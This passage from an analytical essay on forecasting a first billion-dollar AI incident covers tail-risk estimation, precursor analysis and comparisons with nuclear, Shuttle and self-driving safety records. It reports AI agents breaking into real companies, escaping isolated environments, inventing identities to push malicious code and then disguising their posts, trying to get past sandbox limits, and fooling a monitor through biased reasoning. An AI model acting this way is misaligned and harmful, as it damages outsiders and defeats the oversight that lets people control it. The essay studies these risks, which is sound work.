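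The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while Claude Code's user base was doubling. Newcomers tend to be more cautious, so a surge of new users can lower the average risk per session for a while. The risk may rise again as they gain experience. People who have used the tool for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which makes up for some of the lost supervision.

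People also supervise AI less on tasks where mistakes could matter more. In the same data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% did on the most complex tasks, such as searching for unknown security holes. In a post quoted by thezvi, Dean Ball of OpenAI described problems with a model that OpenAI was using internally and warned that "novel risks can emerge" as AI systems work on longer tasks.

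Counting agent-hours instead of runs deals with part of this, because a run that lasts twice as long then counts twice as much. But the twentieth hour of a run may be more dangerous than the first, because an agent that has failed at the obvious approach starts to look for others. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model could not reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into a real company. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and tried several ways of paying for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. Whether the hazard rises within a run is uncertain, because Anthropic has not published how long its uneventful runs lasted.

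More capable models can get past safeguards that used to work. Isolation would have stopped Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. As models get better at finding such vulnerabilities, the same test environment becomes less safe, even if their tendency to misbehave stays the same.

### Why a new model partly resets the record

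Most of the exposure in the record comes from models that companies have replaced or will soon replace. A forecaster can allow for this simply by counting each use of an old model as a fraction of a use of the new one. In the constant-rate row of the table, the chance of a loss in the coming year is 16/31, or 52%, if old use counts in full. If old use counts for half, n falls from 15 to 7.5 and the chance rises to 68%. If it counts for a tenth, the chance is 91%. The 91% figure comes more from the shape-1 prior than from evidence, so a forecaster who discards most of the record needs a better prior, such as one based on how earlier models behaved when they were new.

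The evidence from 2026 supports giving old models partial credit. Four different Claude models were involved in the four break-ins, which suggests that some of the causes carry over from one model to the next, though the shared contractor may explain this better than the models' dispositions do. But the good behaviour of earlier models was a poor guide to Mythos 5. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined in its released models since the Claude 4 series, yet Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. The company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

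### Faults that every copy shares

The Poisson model treats each use as a separate chance of an incident. When all copies of a model share a fault, the chance of a first incident no longer grows in proportion to use. Imagine that a new model has a 2% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and that one use in a million would trigger it. The chance of at least one incident in n uses is then

0.02 × (1 − exp(−n/1,000,000))

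The chance of at least one incident is 1.3% after a million uses and 2% after ten million. It is still 2% after ten billion, because there is only a 2% chance that the fault exists, and if it does, it would almost certainly have appeared within the first ten million uses. The average rate before release is one incident per 50 million uses. A forecaster who treated that rate as an independent chance on every use would estimate an 18% chance of an incident within ten million uses and near certainty within a billion.

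Under this model, most of the risk comes in jumps, when a company releases a model or gives an existing one permissions that expose it to new triggers. If such faults were the only danger, it would be better to count releases than uses. With three major releases a year, the record would contain 12 releases without an incident, and the next three years would bring nine more. The shape-1 prior then gives a chance of 9/21, or 43%, however fast use grows. Growth still matters for faults with very rare triggers. A fault triggered by one use in a hundred billion could stay hidden for a model's whole life at today's volume but appear within months at ten times that volume.

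Shared faults also make the worst cases worse. If the imagined fault exists, ten million uses will set it off about ten times. If many customers encounter the trigger on the same day, such as a faulty software update, their agents may all fail at once. A $10,000 loss is a nuisance for a typical company, but if 100,000 companies each lost that much on the same day, the total would be a billion dollars.

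## What can tests and near misses say about events not yet seen?

Developers test a new model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and then people use it billions of times. If one use in a hundred million triggers a fault, the tests will almost certainly miss it. A forecaster can still learn from the tests by measuring how close the model came to failing on each prompt. The forecaster can also use smaller incidents that could lead to the event. If one kind has happened many times, the forecaster can measure its rate and try to estimate how often it would turn into the event that hasn't happened.

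### Measuring how close a model came to failing

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, trying the query once will almost always show nothing wrong.

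In an ordinary test, the developer samples one answer per query and records whether it was harmful. After 1,000 harmless answers, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the per-use rate at 0.3%, and the developer learns nothing more. But each query has its own elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, which the developer can measure by sampling the query many times. It takes less compute to choose one specific harmful answer and calculate the probability that the model assigns to it. This works even if the model never gives that answer.

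If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few large elicitation probabilities often account for most of the total. If 999 queries have an elicitation probability of one in a billion and one query has 1%, the total is 1.0001%, and nearly all of it comes from that one query. (Jones and colleagues also found cases in which the total was high although no single query was especially dangerous.) The forecaster therefore needs to estimate the largest elicitation probability among millions of future queries after seeing only a thousand.

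Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the largest values in the test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. They assume the one called Gumbel, for which high scores s follow a straight line:

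ln(fraction of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to scores that only one query in a million would reach.

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. In an invented test, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 163,000, and the worst in 1,000 has about 1 in 8,100. −ln p therefore falls from 12 to 9, a drop of a quarter. Taking off another quarter for each further tenfold increase gives about 1 in 850 for the worst query in 10,000, 1 in 160 for the worst in 100,000 and 1 in 5 for the worst in a billion. A developer who saw only 1,000 harmless answers could thus predict that, over a billion queries, some user will probably find a prompt that works one time in five.

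### How accurate were the forecasts?

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true value. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all settings.

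The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. That is possible only if the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of those forecasts must have been of tiny probabilities, since the average error was also below two percentage points.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a developer think the model is safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so this method's forecasts are likely to be somewhat too high.

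Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of misalignment, as opposed to misuse such as getting a model to explain how to make a poison. They had Claude write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set an assistant up for sales, medicine or some other job. They gave Claude multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a change that would temporarily shut it down, and forecast the highest probability of Claude choosing that option under any system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 points and 18 for the simpler method.

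These results are encouraging, but choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from breaking into a server. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and nobody can check whether the straight line holds that far without running the billion queries.

### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

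Sampling every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute, but it can reveal harmful answers that a single sample would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without trying to get around their safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

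An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 samples. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling, a long-established technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves far more often, sample answers from the altered model, and divide the weight of each harmful answer by the factor by which the alteration raised its probability. If the alteration makes an answer 500 times as likely, that answer counts as 1/500. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate, and it matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

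Hardware engineers need a theory to convert failures under strain into an ordinary failure rate. This method doesn't, because the two models' probabilities for each answer give the exact conversion factor. But the altered model still has to misbehave in the same ways as the original, or 500 samples may contain none of the bad answers the original would give.

Some failures may be too rare for even this to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate their probability without finding an input that causes one. In its example, a detector flags an AI engineering assistant's proposal as catastrophic if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If researchers can find the internal feature behind each of the 20, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100, they can estimate the chance of all 20 together as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which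 is far too rare to find by testing. More generally, researchers would describe the range of inputs mathematically, calculate approximately what activity it produces in the network's first layer, and continue layer by layer until they reach the detector's output.

This calculation is attractive mainly because it might expose a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested, and the calculation might pick up that possibility even if the mistakes were too rare for testers to notice. But so far the Alignment Research Center has not beaten importance sampling in its experiments. The estimate in the example would also be too low by 38 powers of ten if a single cause switched on all 20 features together, because the true probability would then be 1 in 100.

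### When real use differs from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption is reasonable if the developer builds the test from last month's conversations and next month's will be similar. It fails when people start using the model for something new or when attackers adapt to the model. Even small differences can matter, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability that a request gets a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

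Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of the misalignment behind the 2026 break-ins. A better extrapolation from those tests would not have helped, because the ten highest scores would all have come from situations unlike the misconfigured exercises in which the misalignment appeared.

Anthropic has since added such situations to its tests, including the simulated hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the rates for two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were only 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier, and its successors' lower rates are weak evidence of a steady decline from one model to the next. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had also carried out real break-ins, so a fairly low rate in this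 exercise does not guarantee safety.

Anthropic has other reasons for caution about the absolute rates, besides the models' correct belief that the exercise was simulated. An automated auditor ran each simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. Most importantly, the company doesn't know how often a model in real use faces an impossible task and unclear permissions. With a rate of 82%, about one run in 1,200 would be harmful if this happens in one run in a thousand, but only about one in 12 million if it happens in one run in ten million.

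In a simplified simulation of the July attack, none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The zero for released models is weak evidence of how likely another such attack is, because OpenAI's models had already carried out the real one. But the contrast suggests that a developer's training methods can greatly change the rate, which is useful to know when a new model has no record of its own.

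### From near-ties to ties

Separating how often a situation arises from how often it ends badly is also the basis of precursor analysis. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, used it to estimate the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. This has never happened and may never happen. They wrote it as

P(vote decides the election) = P(the voter's state is tied) × P(the state decides the election, given that it is tied)

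They took both factors from a model that political scientists use to forecast elections, and got about 1 in 10 million for a close election such as that of 1992. Simple frequencies give a similar answer. In past elections, 18% of state results fell between 48% and 52%. In a state with 2 million voters, that four-point range contains 80,000 possible vote counts, so the chance of any one of them, including an exact tie, is 0.18/80,000, or about 1 in 440,000. If the tied state has 10 electoral votes, the chance that it swings the national result is about 1 in 55, by the paper's rough estimate. Multiplying the two chances gives about 1 in 25 million, averaged over close elections and landslides.

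Earlier scholars had tried to derive the probability from theory alone, in effect treating voters as independent coin flips. Their models ignored how close the election was expected to be, yet Gelman and colleagues found that the chance drops to 1 in hundreds of millions in a landslide. In Gelman's blog post about the paper, titled *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, the risk analyst Jim Hammitt objects that a count of zero is no different in principle from any other count, since a statistician can still calculate an interval. Gelman replies that 50 elections without a tie would give a simple Bayesian estimate of 1/52, which is absurdly high. He would rather use data on near-ties than adjust the prior.

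Precursors work well for tied elections because a tie is just the smallest possible margin. The paper counts 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, of which 585 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes, 293 by fewer than 500, 49 by fewer than 100 and 6 by fewer than 10. The number of elections falls roughly in proportion to the margin, so extending the pattern to a margin of zero is a small step. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow such a pattern. A billion-dollar loss may require things that a small break-in doesn't, such as an agent that can keep control of many systems while people try to remove it.

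### How nuclear engineers weigh near misses

Engineers have a method for handling steps that differ in kind. In 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study accident precursors. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts use event trees, which start with a fault, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. When a real plant loses power, the analysts treat that step as certain and use past failure rates for the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that backup generators fail 1 time in 100 and that, when they do, operators fail to restore power in time in 1 case in 20. The event then had a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in core damage. NRC staff count an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million.

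Analysts screened about 19,400 reports from nuclear power plants for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about one-fourteenth of that, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. Sattison also warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and models kept changing.

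A plain count of precursors would be misleading. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. If AI incidents are similarly uneven, a count that weights them equally will consist mostly of events that contributed little to the total risk.

The programme also depends on knowing about nearly every event. US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, NRC inspectors are permanently on site, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. AI companies have no comparable duty, as the gaps in the reporting rules for the July attack showed.

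### Ten runs out of 122

The most useful AI precursors come from tests in which someone also counted the uneventful runs. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by agents based on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of these actions, in 9 of their 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol agents took the other two, in 1 of their 35 runs (3%). Agents based on the other five models took none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, the rate of runs with such actions could still be up to about 7%.

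In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

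The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

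Experts disagree about how far the results generalise. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and blames the people who set up flawed or permissive tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, considers it significant that models from several developers behave this way despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software and data engineering, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, which suggests that hacking tasks aren't the whole explanation. This supports Hobbhahn only partly, because the simulated tasks were also impossible to finish within the rules. Mythos 5.1 made no such attempts, so the problem may be easier to fix than Hobbhahn's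 argument suggests.

To use these runs to predict a first billion-dollar loss, a forecaster needs a chain of probabilities like the one for a reactor, with each step conditional on the steps before it.

| Step | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent gets a hard task, internet access and weak safeguards | AISI's 122 runs, and similar tests by AI companies | How many such runs take place worldwide each year |
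| The agent acts against outsiders | 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol | The rate for other tasks, and in ordinary use |
| The action gets past people and safeguards | A maintainer rejected AISI's malicious code, but 15 systems installed the package from Anthropic's test | How often each barrier fails, especially against more capable agents |
| The damage reaches a billion dollars before anyone stops it | No case | Almost everything, including whether small break-ins are a useful guide |

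AISI's runs provide good evidence only for the second step, under one set of conditions. Running the challenge another thousand times would make the 21% figure more precise but hardly improve the final estimate, because the last step is much more uncertain.

### Can anyone measure the missing steps?

Researchers can estimate the probabilities of some of the middle steps by replaying incidents. Anthropic restarted several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the plan that led to its harmful package. Mythos 5 backed off in about 23% of these reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. At a similar point in the research model's break-in, however, Opus 5 almost never backed off. The conditional probability that a model continues can therefore vary widely between situations, and a single figure would not show this. Each rerun also covered only one step and made the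 model continue from another model's actions, which may not reflect what it would do in a complete run of its own.

Researchers can test safeguards in the same way. The Claude Code safeguard that would have stopped two of the three July incidents would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. One denied action may be enough to interrupt an attack, so these percentages are not the chance that an attack fails.

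Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If two barriers each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten when they miss the same attacks. The biased reasoning that kept Mythos 5's attack going also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A forecaster therefore learns more from testing several safeguards against the same attack than from testing each one separately.

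### Forecasts from recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database contains many more events, though smaller ones. A hackathon team fitted a Poisson regression to its yearly totals and forecast a 6- to 11-fold rise in recorded incidents by 2030. This model treats each year's total as a random count around an average that grows by the same percentage every year. The team let that percentage change in 2021, when the totals began to climb faster, and gave recent years more weight.

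The model's central forecast rises about 44% a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% range for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The headline figure is based on comparing that range with the team's 2024 total of 215 incidents. Compared with the 2025 estimate of 302, the rise is about four- to eightfold.

The team tested the model by fitting it only to earlier years and forecasting each of the next three in turn. It predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, while the database recorded 98, 149 and 215. The average miss was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. But the simple method was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's lower average error is due entirely to 2024.

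The team describes its 90% ranges as well calibrated because all three results fell inside them. This is weak evidence, since the team adjusted the width of the ranges until all three results fit. Even without that adjustment, three successes out of three would be compatible with ranges that contain the true value only 37% of the time.

The following year was a fairer test. The forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, but the database recorded 362, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The three earlier forecasts had also been too low. The same report gives 233 incidents for 2024, more than the 215 in the team's data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database's editors keep revising the data for past years and rely on public media reports, which probably miss many incidents.

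Recorded counts also depend on the detection probability. If they grow by 44% in a year, harm may have grown by 44% while reporting stayed the same, or harm and reporting may each have grown by 20%. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the recorded counts, which reflect the product of harm and detection probability. The team points out that one person compiled about half of the reports, so a change in that person's workload could look like a change in harm. New reporting laws could also raise the count while reducing harm.

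Most of the growth also has little to do with misalignment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* finds that the share of incidents caused by people and the share caused on purpose have both risen every year since 2021. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. TIME reports that incidents involving malicious users have grown the most, eightfold since 2022. In the hackathon forecast, 206 of the 1,902 incidents in 2030 fall in a category that includes ordinary malfunctions as well as misaligned goals. The forecast gives every incident the same weight, so a fake video of a politician counts as much as a break-in by an AI agent, whereas an NRC analyst would first ask how likely each was to end in a disaster.

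## Which other technologies should AI be compared with?

Forecasters cannot use AI's own record to estimate the last number in that chain, the chance that a small break-in grows into a billion-dollar loss, but they can borrow a rate from another technology. The set of past cases used to calculate that rate is called a reference class. Every event belongs to many reference classes, and each may give a different rate.

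Choosing a comparison class is hard even where data are plentiful. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for all motor vehicles and about 23 for motorcycles. For a 100-mile motorcycle trip, the all-vehicle rate implies a 1 in 920,000 chance of a death, and the motorcycle rate implies about 1 in 43,000. The narrower class is clearly better here, and a class of sober, experienced riders might be better still, but each narrowing leaves fewer deaths to count. For AI, the narrowest class, misaligned systems that have caused a billion-dollar loss, is empty, so the forecaster has to pick a broader one.

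Nuclear power, the Space Shuttle and self-driving cars are useful comparisons because people had put numbers on their safety before the first serious accident.

### Nuclear power: a meltdown after 400 reactor-years

By 1975 large commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years, and no fuel had melted. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the meltdown rate was below 1.5% per reactor-year, or 1 in 67. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the rate at 1 in 20,000. Its team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, combined event trees, which precursor analysts later adopted, with fault trees, which start from a failed system and work back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause the failure. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have known failure rates, so the team could calculate a meltdown rate without any meltdowns to count. They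 estimated that their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*. WASH-1400, a 1975 study, had estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, which implied a 2% chance of a meltdown by that point. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, one per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance was about 10%. The observed rate, one in 400 reactor-years, was 50 times the estimate.

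But one accident cannot show that the true rate was 50 times the 1975 estimate. A rate calculated at the moment of the first accident is usually too high, because if the rate is steady, the first accident has a 63% chance of happening before the average waiting time has passed. US plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, although operators and regulators also changed a great deal after 1979. The *Evaluation* also found that the 1975 probability for a radioactive release like the one at Three Mile Island was consistent with the accident. The study therefore seems to have forecast small releases acceptably but melted fuel poorly.

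The study's omissions are a clearer failing. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an NRC blog post, reports that a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised some calculations and the "soothing tones" of the summary, which ignored the uncertainty. The committee also found that the study's team had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. According to a longer NRC history, the agency withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

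At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps that the core needed. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had correctly identified small leaks of cooling water as a major danger, but none of its accident sequences included operators shutting off those pumps. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake in June 2026 when they reviewed a genuine alert and let the run continue. An analyst drawing a fault tree for AI agents could easily leave out that kind of mistake too.

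### The Space Shuttle: 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the loss, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

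The 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger accident could not have settled the disagreement, because a run that long had a 79% chance of happening even at the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights. But a first loss on flight 25 was almost 800 times as likely at that rate as at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had started 99% sure of the managers' figure, with the engineers' as the only alternative, should have ended up 89% sure that the engineers were right. The programme closed in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of 1 in 68.

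Much of the dispute was about the reference class. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that engineers might get slightly below 1 in 100 with special care. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even 1 in 100 per booster meant 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They had swapped a class with thousands of flights for one with very few, which left them free to assume almost any rate. An AI company could do the same by arguing that its newest model is too well aligned for earlier models to be relevant.

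The managers also misread their precursors. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters. The erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong and might be worse next time. People could make the same mistake with AI break-ins that do little damage, if they treat the gap between that damage and a disaster as a safety margin without knowing what limited the damage.

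A technology's failure rate also depends on its age. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, and 13 came in the first half of that time. In the Crow-AMSAA reliability model, that gives β = 0.3, which is faster improvement than is typical of development programmes. A forecaster who compares a newly released AI model with mature rockets is therefore likely to choose too low a rate.

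### Self-driving cars: 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 divided by the human death rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, developers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

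Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015, but their true death rate could still have been more than 200 times that of human drivers. Paddock warned in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a backup driver at the wheel. Nobody kept a complete count of the miles that all developers had driven, but if the total was about 10 million, one death is nine times the human rate. The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.25 to 56 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate, so Paddock's warning held even after the first death. It would also have been a mistake to find the earlier miles without a death reassuring, since human drivers would have had a 90% chance of covering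 10 million miles without one.

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) announced that the company's cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel. By September 2026 the total was 271 million, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). That is very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test, but mileage alone doesn't pass the test, which also requires that no deaths occur along the way. Waymo's comparison with human drivers concerns injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply roughly 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026.

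An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) supports the direction of Waymo's claim. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, even though the rate per mile fell.

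### The accidents that did not happen

People remember Three Mile Island and *Challenger* because of their accidents, so a forecaster who chooses comparisons from memory will tend to choose technologies that failed. Suppose each of 20 new technologies has a 10% chance of a disaster in its first decade. About two will have one, and books and inquiries will be written about those two. If the forecaster lists only those two, the disaster rate on the list will be 100% rather than 10%.

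*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), a LessWrong essay, uses historical analogies to argue that AI could be catastrophic. Analogies chosen for that purpose can show how a catastrophe might happen, but not how often, because that would require counting the similar situations that ended harmlessly.

A related bias affects people who estimate many risks and then concentrate on the largest. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the "optimizer's curse" to this problem. When estimates contain random errors, the items ranked highest tend to be overestimated. If ten dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the largest estimate will almost certainly be 10%. Choosing the most alarming of several reference classes inflates an estimate in the same way.

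To offset this selection, the list should include a feared event that has not happened. One candidate is a US reactor accident that kills many people. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes a 1957 government study of a hypothetical accident with 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Officials polled experts and put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. No such accident has happened in more than 4,000 reactor-years at US commercial plants.

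This record is reassuring but cannot confirm the experts' figure, because by the rule of three it shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,300. The reference class also depends on which countries are included. Including Soviet reactors means counting Chernobyl, where about 30 people died within months of the 1986 explosion.

The 1975 study contains the kind of conditional probability that is missing for AI. Its team estimated a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year of an accident causing about a billion dollars of damage, so about 1 in 50 meltdowns would be that costly. But they left out damage to the plant itself, and cleaning up the plant after the first meltdown, at Three Mile Island, cost about a billion dollars. Anyone who forecasts a billion-dollar AI loss should therefore specify whether the developer's own losses count.

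### What the comparisons imply for AI

To apply these rates to AI, a forecaster has to decide what corresponds to a reactor-year, a flight or a mile. The table assumes ten companies developing frontier models, three major releases a year from each, and five billion agent-hours of use a year. It converts miles to hours at 25 miles per hour. The car rates are for a death, and the others are for a loss of roughly a billion dollars or worse. Shuttle losses fit the second group because a shuttle cost more than a billion dollars to replace.

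| Reference class | Estimate or benchmark beforehand | Record | Unit for AI | Chance for AI in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown at a US reactor | 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 1 in about 400, up to 1979 | One company operating for a year | 0.05% from the estimate, 2.5% from the record |
| Mass-death accident at a US reactor | About 1 in a million per reactor-year | None in more than 4,000 | One company operating for a year | 0.001% from the estimate, at most about 0.8% from the record |
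| Loss of a Space Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 (managers) or 1 in 100 (engineers) per flight | 2 in 135 | One major model release | 0.03% or 26% from the estimates, 36% from the record |
| Death caused by a self-driving test car | 1 in 92 million miles (human drivers) | 1 in perhaps 10 million | One agent-hour | Nearly 100% from either |

For a billion-dollar loss, the records alone give anything from under 1% to 36%, and the advance estimates extend the range down to 0.001%. The choice of unit and the end date add more uncertainty. If a shuttle flight is matched to a company's whole year instead of one release, 36% becomes 14%. If the US reactor record is extended to the present, 2.5% becomes about 0.2%.

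The last row is clearly wrong as a guide to coding agents. Even the human driving rate would imply more than a thousand deaths a year from five billion agent-hours, but no coding agent is known to have killed anyone. A record of zero events can therefore rule out a reference class, although it can't identify the right one.

It can also improve an average over several classes. The simple average of the first three rows is 13% a year, using 0.1% for mass-death accidents (the average under the Jeffreys prior). Their geometric mean, which gives less influence to the largest value, is about 2%. If AI companies had operated at the assumed scale for the past four years without a billion-dollar loss, their record would cover 40 company-years and 120 releases. The chance of such a record would be 17% at the shuttle's rate, 90% at the meltdown rate and over 99% at the mass-death rate. Weighting the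 classes by these chances lowers the simple average from 13% to 4%.

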